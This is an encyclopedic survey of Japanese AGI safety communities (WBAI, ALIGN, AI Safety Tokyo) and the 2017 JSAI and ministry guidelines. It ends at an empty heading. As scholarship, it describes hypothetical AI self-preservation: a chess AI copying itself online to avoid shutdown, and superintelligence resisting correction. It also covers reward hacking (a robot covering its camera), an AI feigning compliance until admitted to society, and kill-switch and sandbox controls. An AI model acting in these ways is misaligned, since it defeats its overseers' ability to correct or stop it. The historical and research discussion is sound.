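# AGI safety research communities in Japan

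## What the Japanese groups are, and how to tell a separate origin from an imported one

Japan has two overlapping communities of researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could solve the broad range of problems humans can, and on how people could live with it. The older community formed around a seminar on brain-inspired AI that opened in December 2013. Its members set out to build such a machine openly and debated its dangers as they worked. The newer community dates from 2023 and describes its work as AI alignment, a field that developed mostly in the United States and Britain. It includes the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that supports alignment research, and AI Safety Tokyo, a discussion group. According to *勉強会しませんか*, AI Safety Tokyo's invitation to its study group, AI Safety Tokyo meets in English and ALIGN in Japanese.

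How much of this work starts from its own premises, and how much adopts an agenda from abroad? The Japan Alignment Conference's *Event details* gives the organizers' answer, describing safety research in Japan and the West as having progressed "mostly independently of one another". The London company Conjecture and the Japanese company Araya held the workshop in Tokyo in March 2023 with alignment researchers from Japan, the United States and Britain.

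That is probably too strong for the older community. In a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, Hiroshi Yamakawa, one of the community's founders, recalls answering a survey on the arrival of human-level AI (*Full Transcript*, 2017). Nick Bostrom and others at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran the survey around 2011–12, so at least one founder had been in touch with the Oxford group before the first seminar. Yamakawa's colleague Yutaka Matsuo attended the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, and Jaan Tallinn of the same institute spoke at a government forum in Tokyo that March. Tallinn is also listed on the 2023 programme.

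The people are also hard to sort, because several belong to both communities. Five names recur:

- Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher trained in physics, chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), the non-profit that grew out of the seminar, and is also a director of ALIGN, according to the Alignment Forum's *Hiroshi Yamakawa*, a biographical page.
- Koichi Takahashi, who works on computational biology and AI for science at the research institute RIKEN and at Keio University, chairs ALIGN and was already co-representative of WBAI in 2017.
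- Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo helped to start the whole brain architecture work, and by 2017 was vice-chair of WBAI and head of the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.
- Naoya Arakawa works at WBAI, as Arakawa (2019) mentions in a talk on human-like AI, and helped to translate Takahashi's main paper on the future of machine intelligence into English.
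- Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist and the chief executive of Araya, co-organized the 2023 conference and co-founded ALIGN.

Ideas travel between the two communities by the same route. Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) proposed a field of study for a world in which humans cannot control superintelligence. They published the proposal, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, in the report series of the older community's AGI interest group, although Yamakawa and Yusuke Hayashi were by then directors of ALIGN. Readers can therefore infer very little about where an idea came from based on its author's affiliation.

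### The basic terms

Yamakawa described AGI to the Future of Life Institute as intelligence that can solve problems its designers did not anticipate. A program that only plays shogi falls outside the definition, however well it plays. Superintelligence means a machine intelligence far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes control, which concerns whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than they are, from alignment, which concerns whether the system's goals would stay consistent with human values. These are separate problems because people might be unable to stop an aligned system, or able to switch off a misaligned one.

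Definitions of alignment also differ on whose intentions count. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) presents two. One, from a scientific report for the British government, requires a system's goals and behaviour to be in line with its developer's values and intentions. The other, from the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, requires systems to act in "our collective interests". Takahashi wants a scope wide enough to cover whole societies of people and machines, which fits the second definition better.

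An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. Yamakawa warned his interviewers that the literal Japanese translation, "survival risk", has different nuances and may puzzle Japanese readers. Unusually, he worried most that more and more decision-makers, perhaps including advanced AIs, would each have the power to exterminate humanity. He gave much less attention to a single runaway machine.

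Losing control of AI need not end in extinction. According to *On Controllability of AI* (2020), it means only that humans are no longer in charge and "superintelligence decides everything". A good deal of Japanese work gives up on control but still aims for human survival.

### The agenda formed in the United States and Britain

The central argument of the English-language field supposes that engineers build a very capable system that plans towards a goal, and that they specify the goal slightly wrongly. Nearly any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources, keeps running, and nobody rewrites the goal. A system that plans well would therefore tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off or corrected, though nobody gave it either aim. This tendency is called instrumental convergence, and the usual references are a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*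 (2014).

Bostrom's book gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to make paperclips, which could ruin humanity through efficiency, without malice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes from the same book the conclusion that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it exists, would prevent humans from replacing it or changing its preferences. If that is right, people have to solve the problem before anyone builds the system, because they get no second attempt. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) holds that nothing since Bostrom's book has significantly changed this core message.

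The argument holds only if machines actually plan towards fixed goals over long periods and engineers fail to specify those goals well. The argument alone doesn't establish how likely either condition is.

Four lines of research make up much of the practical work, and all four appear on Takahashi's map of the field:

- Learning from human feedback: people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer.
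- Interpretability: researchers examine the internal workings of a neural network to find out what it computes and how.
- Evaluations: testers measure what a model can do, and what it tends to do, especially where the result could be dangerous.
- Scalable oversight: researchers look for ways in which people, often with the help of other AI systems, can supervise work too long or too difficult for them to check alone.

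Few Japanese researchers had taken up this programme by mid-2024. Takahashi spoke of only "a minor presence" in alignment, and the organizers of the 2023 conference had the same impression. Their report, the *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, distinguishes AI safety, which people in Japan did discuss, from alignment ideas, which had received "very little attention". This view comes from inside the alignment field, so it would leave out Japanese work on the same dangers that went under another name.

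### Four questions for telling the origins apart

Four questions do better than membership lists at separating a homegrown idea from an imported one:

1. What does the work assume about whether humans can control a superintelligence?
2. Whose work does it cite?
3. Who organized it, and who paid?
4. What research method does it use?

Japanese positions on human control of AI range widely, even within one career. In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa said he had suggested a network kill switch as a general way to limit AI systems that run on the internet. In a 2015 text, he had imagined a future ecosystem of humans and AIs that would be too vast for any person to understand, but whose basic directions humans could still control. *Life revolution scenario*, by Yamakawa and Matsuo, instead proposes handing technological rule to a society of digital life forms (autonomous machine intelligences that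 maintain themselves), which would leave humans little control.

Doubt about whether AI can be controlled doesn't reliably indicate a Japanese origin, though. *On Controllability of AI* expresses this doubt in English, and *Keep the Future Human* refers readers to a volume of results on uncontrollability by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The disagreement is more about what to do next. *Keep the Future Human* concludes that humanity should block the development of AGI and superintelligence. Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, thinks halting development would be difficult and wants people to prepare for life after a failure to halt it. Someone who shared his doubts about control but thought a ban was feasible would have much less reason to accept his proposal.

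Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead because they show what an author had read by the time of writing, not where the idea came from. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that he came to see the importance of what is now called recursive self-improvement, an AI's capacity to improve its own ability to improve itself, in the late 1990s. He learned only in the late 2000s that others had thought of it long before. Similarly, when he was working on reinforcement learning (training by reward) around 1990, he took about two years to hear of Chris Watkins's Q-learning, a well-known method of that kind. If his memory is right, a later paper of his that cited English work on self-improvement would make the idea look imported even though he had reached it independently. However, the evidence is thin, because he was recalling the idea some twenty years later and no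 publication from the time supports his account.

Evidence about who funded and organized a piece of work has a different weakness, since it shows who wanted the work done but not what it contained. Conjecture and Araya paid for the 2023 conference with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of the English-speaking effective altruism movement. The programme still included a slot for Japanese safety research, a talk by Yamakawa on digital minds and one by Kanai on consciousness. The older community had Japanese sponsors. Dwango, an internet company best known for a video-sharing site, opened an AI laboratory under Yamakawa in 2014 as a long-term investment, without seeking a profit from it.

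Groups are less likely to borrow a method by accident, so method is a useful sign of origin. WBAI tries to build AGI from machine-learning modules connected in the same way as regions of the brain, while most of the four English-language lines above train, inspect or test existing models. But a method can't always be labelled simply as Japanese or imported. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, the mathematics of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. When Hayashi (2025) explained it to a Japanese audience in *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons of AI alignment"), he cited both Watanabe's 2009 book and several English-language posts from 2023 that apply the theory to neural networks. The theory's use in alignment therefore seems to have reached ALIGN at least partly through English-language work.

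Mixed answers like this are common, so all four questions are needed. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, takes from Bostrom the "singleton", a single superintelligence that gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Japanese public research grants funded the work. Takahashi also tightened Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, from a lead large enough for complete world domination to having an effective countermeasure to every possible move an opponent could make. He then asked whether physics allows any agent to gain such an advantage. A reader who looked only at the reference list would classify the paper as imported and miss most of its content.

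Yamakawa's 2024 proposal for Post-Singularity Symbiosis goes further, using American and British vocabulary and arguments against the programme they came from. He cites Bostrom and Omohundro for the claim that a superintelligence would seek to preserve itself, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early American writer on AI risk, on how hard it is to keep human values intact. He accepts these arguments but works from nearly the opposite of the usual assumption that research can keep such a machine under human control, although he grants a "non-zero possibility" that somebody will find a way. A reference list would not show any local influence, but he says that Japanese culture has undoubtedly influenced the idea, since he is Japanese himself, and that this may bias it.

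### Principal dates

The starting date depends on which community one means. Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, dates the first AI safety gatherings in Japan to 2018. Takahashi starts in 2015, with meetings of academics on AI and society, and Yamakawa's own account starts in 2013.

- 19 December 2013: Yamakawa and his colleagues hold the first open seminar on whole brain architecture.
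- October 2014: Dwango opens its AI laboratory.
- August 2015: WBAI begins work as a non-profit, a date that Arakawa and Yamakawa (2016), in *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, record.
- 2017: The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issues draft guidelines for AI research and development, with Takahashi among its experts.
- June 2018: Takahashi presents his scenarios for machine intelligence to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.
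- January 2023: AI Safety Tokyo starts, according to its self-introduction, AI Safety Tokyo's *自己紹介*.
- 11–12 March 2023: Conjecture and Araya hold the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo.
- 14 February 2024: The government sets up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), whose own chronology is in a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025).
- 20 June 2024: Yamakawa publishes his proposal for Post-Singularity Symbiosis in English.
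- 30 June 2024: Takahashi presents ALIGN, which by then has about 100 active members, at an open forum on AI governance.
- 1 January 2026: ALIGN opens a chapter on symbiosis between humans and AIs, with a greeting from its chairman, Yamakawa (2026), in *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter*.
- 2026: The annual international conference that began in Tokyo in 2023 moves to Oxford, for want of funding in Tokyo by Koskinen's account.

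## The revival of AGI research, 2013 to 2017

Some of the groundwork for Japan's AGI revival predates the first whole brain architecture seminar, held in December 2013. Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu Laboratories, was already running a session on brain science and AI at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013, its third year, the session had 17 talks and an audience of 40 to 60 (Yamakawa and Morikawa, 2013, in the society's journal). Many of the talks were about measuring the brain and applying the results, from brain-wave sensors to neuromarketing. Only one topic on Yamakawa and Morikawa's list mentioned general-purpose AI by name.

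The same journal ran a special issue that May on the singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to design their own successors. In *Editors' Introduction to "Singularity Age"*, Yamakawa, Wagatsuma and Yoshida (2013) presented the theme as coevolution with superhuman intelligence. Foreign speakers also took part, including the American forecaster Paul Saffo, who joined a discussion that Dutton, Maeno and colleagues (2013) published as *Origin of Singularity*.

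Attending the fifth international AGI conference in Oxford in 2012 prompted Yamakawa to start organizing AGI research in Japan, according to Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who leads the international AGI Society, chaired the conference.

### The seminar

In the summer of 2013, Yamakawa, Matsuo and Yuuji Ichisugi began to discuss whether a brain-like AI had become feasible. Ichisugi worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. Yamakawa recalled in August 2015 that they took encouragement from advances in neuroscience and in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They opened the seminar at the end of 2013. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the seminar's Facebook group had more than 4,300 participants by April 2017.

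In his January 2014 slides on AIST's website, Ichisugi described the goal as a machine that can do the same tasks as people, including dangerous, dirty and monotonous jobs and heavy intellectual work. He thought the shortest and surest way to build one was to understand the brain's architecture and borrow from it, as engineers might take hints from birds to build a good aeroplane.

Ichisugi also compared the brain to a computer, though he called the comparison very rough. In the brain areas that learn from reward, the connections between neurons correspond to a program, and the firing of the neurons corresponds to the counter that tracks which step is running. The hippocampus serves as memory, and the emotional system sets the machine's purpose. In this comparison, the hard problem is how the machine could acquire its programs and data structures efficiently, and Ichisugi saw deep learning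 as one useful tool for that.

His draft roadmap began with pattern recognition, moved through robot control and simple labour, and ended with advanced language processing, whose date it left uncertain. In fact, AI became capable of advanced language processing well before general manual labour.

By May 2015, after about a year and a half of seminars, Ichisugi felt that no major obstacle stood in the way of imitating the whole brain's architecture. He presented this as a personal impression in a second set of slides at AIST. The gains he listed were in understanding, such as how planning relates to reinforcement learning that uses a model of the world. He planned to spend the next two years on his own model of the cerebral cortex, which he considered the biggest bottleneck.

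### Shogi and the Dwango laboratory

The first corporate money came through shogi, or Japanese chess. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that Dwango had hosted matches between professional players and computer programs since 2010, and that its chairman, Nobuo Kawakami, organized them. Kawakami saw that the professionals were finding it increasingly hard to win. By 2014, in Yamakawa's judgement, the programs had caught up with the top human player. The matches and his experience as a manager influenced Kawakami, and he began to think about opening an AI laboratory.

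Kawakami attended the third whole brain architecture seminar and became interested in the approach. Yamakawa received an offer to work on the new laboratory. He had his own connection to shogi, having worked with RIKEN's brain scientists from about 2007 on experiments into shogi players' intuition.

The laboratory opened in October 2014 with Yamakawa as director. He said that small teams did its AGI work, but he gave no budget. One project studied intuitive physics, the naive understanding of objects that a child develops from birth. He credited Josh Tenenbaum's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with starting this line of research. Ichisugi and Matsuo became visiting researchers at the laboratory, so all three men behind the seminar were now connected to Dwango.

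Dwango didn't expect a quick profit from the research, but in 2015 Yamakawa, who badly wanted Japan not to be left behind, made a commercial argument for it. Google earned more from advertising whenever its AI improved, and could put the money back into AI. No Japanese internet company had a business model like that. Japanese engineers were good at programming robots by hand, but he expected that advantage to disappear suddenly once robots learned from data.

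### The AGI interest group

*Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* (Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, 2014) gave the society's members an overview of approaches to AGI and its prospects. Ryutaro Ichise, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, then worked with Yamakawa to set up a special interest group within the society.

The group held its founding symposium at the institute on 30 September 2015, with Goertzel as keynote speaker. The event was free and lasted under two hours. In the announcement, the group said that AGI research was picking up, mainly in Europe and America, and that deep learning had made a goal once thought very difficult look worth investing in. It concluded that Japan needed a body to support such research at home (SIG-AGI, 2015).

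It has lasted. SIG-AGI (2026) announced the group's thirty-second meeting for 19 March 2026, still under the society's auspices.

### WBAI and its 2030 target

The seminar's organizers turned it into a non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, in August 2015. Its vision is a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity, and its mission is to promote the open development of whole brain architecture. Neither statement mentions control. Yamakawa described the vision in almost the same words in a January 2017 lecture.

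The founders wanted a non-profit because they were worried about who would own AGI. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that AGI built privately might not benefit the public. If many people developed it together on a shared platform, with the brain as a common plan, it would be hard for anyone to claim it as theirs. He wanted human-friendly AGI to become "a public good for all of mankind". He also thought it would be easier to give human values to an AI modelled on the brain.

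WBAI sought companies as supporting members. The Dwango laboratory supported it and also developed the technology itself. By 2017 WBAI's volunteers had a Slack group, met every other week and held occasional small hackathons. The seminar continued every two months, with speakers from neuroscience and machine learning.

WBAI's official goal was to achieve AGI by around 2030, a date it chose by averaging the estimates of people involved in the organization. Yamakawa himself thought it could come sooner. He was inclined to agree with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the singularity and had predicted human-level AI by 2029.

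The average is weak evidence because people who expect AGI in a century are unlikely to join a group trying to build it now. Yamakawa partly conceded this when he said that an organization promoting AGI would not announce a date a hundred years away.

His technical argument was that engineers already had rough counterparts for several parts of the brain. He estimated that deep learning could partly explain about half the functions of the neocortex. Researchers had also linked reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia and were modelling the cerebellum as a simple neural network. If a third of the work was done, he said, solving one problem after another would eventually complete the rest.

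The argument depends on the remaining parts being about as hard as the first ones. It also gives little weight to connecting them, though Yamakawa himself said in the same interview that the architecture for combining learning modules was becoming the more important problem.

### What they said about danger

Yamakawa publicly discussed the risk of badly specified goals before WBAI began its work. In the August 2015 interview, he illustrated Omohundro's argument by saying that an AI told only to win at chess might copy itself over the internet in case somebody switched it off. He warned that hostility to humans could emerge as a goal in the same way.

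At the time, he agreed with Bostrom that the answer was to design the AI's values, contain it properly, and work out methods of control before it overtook people. He expected this to make the risk small enough. Nine years later, his Post-Singularity Symbiosis proposal started from nearly the opposite assumption.

Yamakawa was less worried by a scenario from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, in which people who want to make way for superintelligent machines fight a world war against people who put human survival first. He found this unrealistic because it assumes that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, but he thought the possible harm was too great to ignore completely. He also warned that people could deliberately do great damage with AI, as they could with nuclear technology and biotechnology.

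He hoped for a soft singularity that people would notice only after it was over. In it, advanced AIs would have two highest goals, the happiness of everyone and the survival of humanity, and would balance them when they conflicted. He thought they would conflict because people who are all alike may get along better but are easier to wipe out. He had described a similar vision a month earlier, in which humans and AIs shared an ecosystem.

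By 2017 he spoke about safety with more urgency. The Future of Life Institute asked him whether it was too early to work on it, citing two well-known views. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had replied that developing AI without working on safety was more like spending billions to move people to Mars with no plan for what they would breathe.

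Yamakawa sided with Russell and wanted safety work to move ahead quickly. He said that people tend to assume things will stay all right because they have been so far, and that they should correct for that bias in this case.

Yamakawa's views on the speed of AI progress help explain the urgency. Kurzweil expected AI to match one person in 2029 and all of humanity combined around 2045, but Yamakawa thought getting from the first level to the second might take "a few days or a few months". Shogi programs, written by one or a few programmers, had needed only a few years to go from the level of top players to well beyond it. He argued that a human-level AGI could do AI research itself, that its owners could run large numbers of copies day and night, and that investment would rise sharply once general systems became valuable enough.

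He allowed for a possible technological bottleneck, such as needing enormous amounts of electricity to run so many AGIs. His estimate of days or months therefore depends on the hardware and power already being available.

In 2015 he had expected the singularity to last several years or perhaps more than a decade. The two forecasts are easier to reconcile than they look, because the earlier one included a long period in which people and machines would speed up research together before machines could do it alone.

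The Future of Life Institute's shorter, edited version of the conversation, *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), omits the remark about days or months, Yamakawa's answer to the Oxford survey, and his comments on translating "existential risk". As a result, it presents a milder forecast and shows less of his contact with researchers abroad.

The translation problem was more about wording than the idea. The interviewers raised existential risk because the Dwango laboratory's website already discussed it, using Easter Island as an analogy.

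Yamakawa also thought about the size of the risk in terms of a "half-life" for humanity, calculated from the number of people or other decision-makers who could wipe it out and the share of them who would want to. If N of them each independently have a small chance p of doing so in any given year, humanity's chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), and the half-life is roughly 0.69/(Np) years.

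Yamakawa took ten million people as his example but gave no figure for p. If p were one in a billion per year, the half-life would be about 69 years, and doubling the number of people would halve it. He knew the real calculation would be much more complicated, since other people would try to stop anyone reaching for the button, and he wasn't sure how valuable the exercise would be.

This model is in tension with WBAI's mission. If the danger grows with the number of actors who can do great harm, developing AGI in the open could increase that number, even though it keeps any one company from owning the result. Yamakawa came closest to an answer when he predicted that governments and bodies such as the United Nations would control AI, and that some AI systems would monitor others. He admitted that a good strategy for complete safety "remains elusive".

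Other Japanese researchers were more concerned with AGI's effects on work and society, the subject of the first two papers in the AGI interest group's report series. Sakurai (2015), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Social Design*, expected machines to outcompete people and human employment to disappear. He concluded that AGI researchers and social scientists would have to redesign society together. Ema (2015), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted people from many fields involved from the start, because AGI could influence human value judgements as well as ways of life. She suggested that researchers begin managing the risks and discussing them publicly before any crisis.

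The economist Tomohiro Inoue expressed the labour question mathematically at the society's 2016 conference. *The Second Great Divergence* starts from what he called a Cobb-Douglas-type economy. In the textbook version, output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines, L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, so the supply of labour limits growth.

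If AGI can replace human labour perfectly, that limit disappears and output becomes Y = A·K. Each new machine then adds as much as the last. If the economy reinvests a fixed share s of its output, capital grows at the rate s·A, before wear and tear, so the growth rate rises as technology improves. Inoue predicted that economies with AGI would pull away from those without it in the first half of this century. The result depends heavily on the assumption that AGI replaces labour perfectly. If even a few essential tasks still need people, labour could still limit growth.

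The interest group kept this emphasis and proposed a session on AGI and its impact on society for JSAI's 2017 conference, which JSAI (2016) advertised to members. Yamakawa shared the economic worry, fearing that a widening gap between people who could and couldn't use AI would cause unrest and even war. He suggested a basic income of 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month as one possible remedy.

### How independent was the revival?

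The evidence of Japanese roots is strongest on the technical side. In his January 2017 lecture, Yamakawa called combining reinforcement learning and deep learning his dream of the 1990s, and he listed the publications: a 1992 doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, a 1995 paper on layered networks that form their own internal representations, and a 1997 paper on a robot that hands over objects. He said he could not join the pieces into one learning system at the time. The brain science session also seems to have started before he went to Oxford in 2012, since 2013 was its third year.

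He recalled arriving at the idea of self-improving AI by himself, but none of the titles he listed is about it. He told the Future of Life Institute that he called the idea "creative intelligence" in the 1990s, but his recollection isn't enough to establish how close that was to self-improving AI. He may have been thinking of a machine that invents new things, and come to see it as a machine that redesigns itself only after reading other people's work.

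The contacts with researchers abroad are easier to date, although the evidence for some of them also comes from Yamakawa's memory. In the Oxford survey, he gave 2023 as his estimate for human-level AI. His answer doesn't show that he took his views from Bostrom's circle, since he could have answered without having read their work.

The Oxford conference is stronger evidence of international influence, because Yamakawa reportedly named it as the reason he began AGI activities in Japan. If so, the international movement partly influenced the decision to organize around AGI, although the interest in copying the brain was older and local.

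Matsuo's visit to Asilomar in 2017 shows that the contact continued and reached beyond Yamakawa, but it came more than three years after the first seminar, so it can't help explain how the revival began. Matsuo already knew the subject before the visit. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, an article Matsuo and Nishida wrote in 2016, had told Japanese readers about the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

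Japanese researchers seem to have taken their ideas about the dangers of AGI mostly from abroad. By 2015 Yamakawa was explaining the risk using the work of Omohundro and Bostrom. In his conference paper on the singularity, *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*, Matsuda (2014) took his dates from Kurzweil. Sakurai's race with machines also recalls *Race Against the Machine*, an American book on automation and jobs that had been translated into Japanese.

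Some Japanese researchers noticed the imbalance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Future Society* (2015), Ema described five British and American projects on the long-term future and argued that Japan needed its own discussion of the values built into AI and the responsibilities of AI researchers.

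## The 2017 ethics and development guidelines

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) set up an ethics committee in December 2014, after changes to its journal's name and cover became a public talking point, according to the *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society* (2017) by the Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society. Matsuo chaired the committee. Ema, who called in 2015 for a Japanese discussion of AI researchers' responsibilities, was one of its nine members by June 2016, along with a science-fiction writer and a science journalist.

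Matsuo recalled in JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017) that the members began by asking what AI ethics was and found it hard to agree even on what AI was. They settled on a code for researchers as a basis for further talks. Matsuo also wanted a code as a defence. In slides from June 2016, he warned that people outside the field might issue ill-considered "three laws of AI" at any moment, and he didn't want the subject to become a political or marketing tool.

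### From the draft to the nine articles

The committee brought a draft code of ten articles to an open discussion at the society's conference on 6 June 2016. The philosopher Shun Tutiya, a panellist, thought AI researchers should not yet talk about the ethics of AI. In his slides he gave two reasons: the researchers had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for their results, and they were only one element of a society that has AI in it. He still wanted a code, because it would show that researchers accepted the ethics of ordinary citizens and professionals and were not a cult. He advised them not to declare anything they couldn't do.

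After further comments from the public, ethicists and the journal's editors, the committee finished a new version in December 2016. The board approved it in 2017 as JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017). The first eight articles set out duties for members:

1. contribute to humanity's peace, safety and welfare
2. respect laws and contracts, and never use AI with the intention of harming others
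3. respect privacy
4. be fair
5. attend to safety and control
6. be honest about the limits of AI systems
7. check the effects of their work and warn society of dangers
8. learn from the public and keep improving themselves

The June draft did not mention control, but in Article 5 of the final version, members acknowledge "their responsibility in keeping AI under control" and promise always to pay attention to safety and controllability. The committee also replaced the draft's requirement that researchers enlighten society and correct its mistaken ideas about AI with a requirement that they learn from society.

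Nobody checks whether members keep these promises. In a statement accompanying the guidelines, Matsuo (2017) said there was no immediate plan to test submitted papers or research projects against them. He wanted to start a conversation with the public and to show that researchers were not mad scientists.

### Article 9

The ninth article is about AI itself. In the English version, AI can join society, as a full member or a "quasi-member", only if it follows the other articles as JSAI members do. The Japanese original is milder, because its heading calls the article a request and it requires only that AI be able to follow the guidelines as members do. Both versions set a condition for entering society, but meeting it doesn't guarantee entry. Neither version covers AI that remains a tool.

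The June draft had no such article, though the committee had already written its privacy rule to cover both researchers and systems containing AI.

If a system isn't a moral agent, and so can't understand why an act is wrong or answer for it, the easiest way to read Article 9 is as a duty for developers to build systems that behave as the articles require. This reading works for privacy and fairness, since a tester can check whether a system leaks personal data or treats groups of people unequally. It works badly where the guidelines depend on a state of mind. A system without intentions would trivially satisfy the ban on intending harm, and it could never act on its conscience, as the preamble requires of researchers.

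Article 5 is odder still, because an AI that followed it as a member does would share responsibility for keeping AI under control. That is reasonable to ask of the AGI that Yamakawa expected, which would do AI research and so count as a maker of AI, but it would presumably also leave the system supervising itself.

The article can also be read as an entrance test, in which people would watch how an AI behaved and admit it to society if it kept the rules. But a system that plans far ahead could keep the rules until it was admitted for reasons of its own, so good behaviour alone wouldn't be enough to justify admitting it.

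Matsuo explained that the article makes the guidelines reflexive, meaning that they apply to what researchers make under them. He compared this with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which govern the robots in Asimov's fiction. The comparison is loose, because Asimov's robots must obey people and no JSAI article requires AI to obey anyone. Article 7 would even require an AI to warn the public about dangers in its own work, possibly against its owner's wishes.

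He also thought the Japanese public would find it natural to imagine AI as a member of society, because many people had grown up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, cartoon robots who live among humans. Meanwhile, the EU was discussing legal personhood for robots. Above all, the committee wanted to provoke questions, such as what it means to be a member of society and what it would mean for AI to comply with the guidelines. When Matsuo presented the article at the society's open discussion in May 2017, he said that the technology did not exist yet and that the article was for future high-level AI.

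Tutiya's advice from the year before counts against the article. He wanted researchers to settle their own responsibilities first, and nobody knew how to make an AI follow a professional code. Giving a machine duties may also make it easier for its makers to blame it. The other eight articles still bind the makers, but the committee did not say who would answer for a quasi-member that broke the rules. In a 2023 lecture at AIST, the philosopher Yuko Murakami still listed whether AI can be an agent, and what a moral agent is, as questions for AI ethics. If the aim was to raise questions, the article did that, but it didn't give engineers a standard they could use.

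The article seems to have originated in Japan. Ema called the principle unique in her survey of recent documents at the May 2017 discussion. The Asilomar AI Principles can't be its source, because the Future of Life Institute published them in January 2017, a month after the committee had finished its text. By Matsuo's own account, though, some of the article's elements came from foreign sources, Asimov and the EU.

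### The March 2017 forum and the kill switch

The Japanese government introduced its own principles for AI development to the G7 information ministers in April 2016, and the ministers agreed to continue the discussion. That October, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set up an advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to draft guidelines for that discussion. Its members included executives from Google, IBM, Microsoft and the large Japanese electronics companies, as well as lawyers, economists and computer scientists.

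Takahashi, Yamakawa and Matsuo were members and also joined the committee on the research and development principles. Takahashi and Yamakawa joined another committee, on impact and risk. The membership lists identify Takahashi as head of a biochemical simulation laboratory at RIKEN, and he later described his role simply as that of an expert. No published account shows which parts of the guidelines he influenced.

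The ministry held a forum on the planned guidelines at the University of Tokyo on 14 and 15 March 2017. Yamakawa described the forum to the Future of Life Institute. About 200 people attended. Besides Tallinn, the foreign speakers included Edward Felten of the White House science office and Greg Corrado of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group. In a panel on risk, speakers compared an AI with a human subordinate. They said autonomy makes either one useful and risky, so someone has to limit it.

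To set those limits, Yamakawa suggested a network kill switch for AI that runs in the internet cloud, though he gave no design in the interview. An AI that acts through the network can do little once somebody cuts its connection. However, the switch has to disconnect every copy, and it would come too late for a program that had already spread across the internet, like the chess AI in Yamakawa's 2015 example.

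### Controllability and safety in the ministry's draft

This work produced the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D GUIDELINES for International Discussions*, dated 28 July 2017. The draft has nine principles, each with a comment. The third reads, "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems."

The comment divides this into work before and after release. Before release, developers should assess the risks by verification (checking that the system is formally consistent) and validation (checking that it does what it should), for example through experiments in a laboratory or a secure sandbox. They should also consider whether humans "or other trustworthy AI systems" could supervise the system effectively and, if necessary, shut it down, repair it or cut it off from networks. Cutting it off from networks is close to Yamakawa's kill switch. He may have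 contributed the idea as a committee member, but it is also an obvious one.

A footnote lists reward hacking among the risks to look for, meaning that a system formally achieves its goal but defeats the developer's intention. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its own camera. The drafters took the term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and for verification they cited the Future of Life Institute's research priorities. This part of the draft therefore relies largely on foreign research, even though the Japanese government had started the G7 discussion.

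The fourth principle, on safety, is narrower than its name suggests. Developers should consider that AI systems will not harm the life, body or property of users or others "through actuators (the parts that move a machine) or other devices". The suggested measures suit robots and cars, such as limiting the kinetic energy of moving parts or adding automatic brakes. For harm done by a purely digital AGI, developers would have to look to other principles, mainly controllability.

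The guidelines mention AGI in a footnote. The drafters mainly had in mind narrow AI, which was already in use, but their definition also includes AGI if it can change its own outputs or programs by learning. They also listed loss of control among the risks the guidelines should reduce.

Two features of the draft limit what it could do about that risk. It is "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law", which the drafters considered appropriate for a technology still in development. They also excluded work in closed spaces such as laboratories and well-secured sandboxes, partly out of respect for academic freedom. A project to build AGI might spend its riskiest early stages in such a space, where safety would depend on how well the sandbox contained the system.

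### Doubts about the singularity

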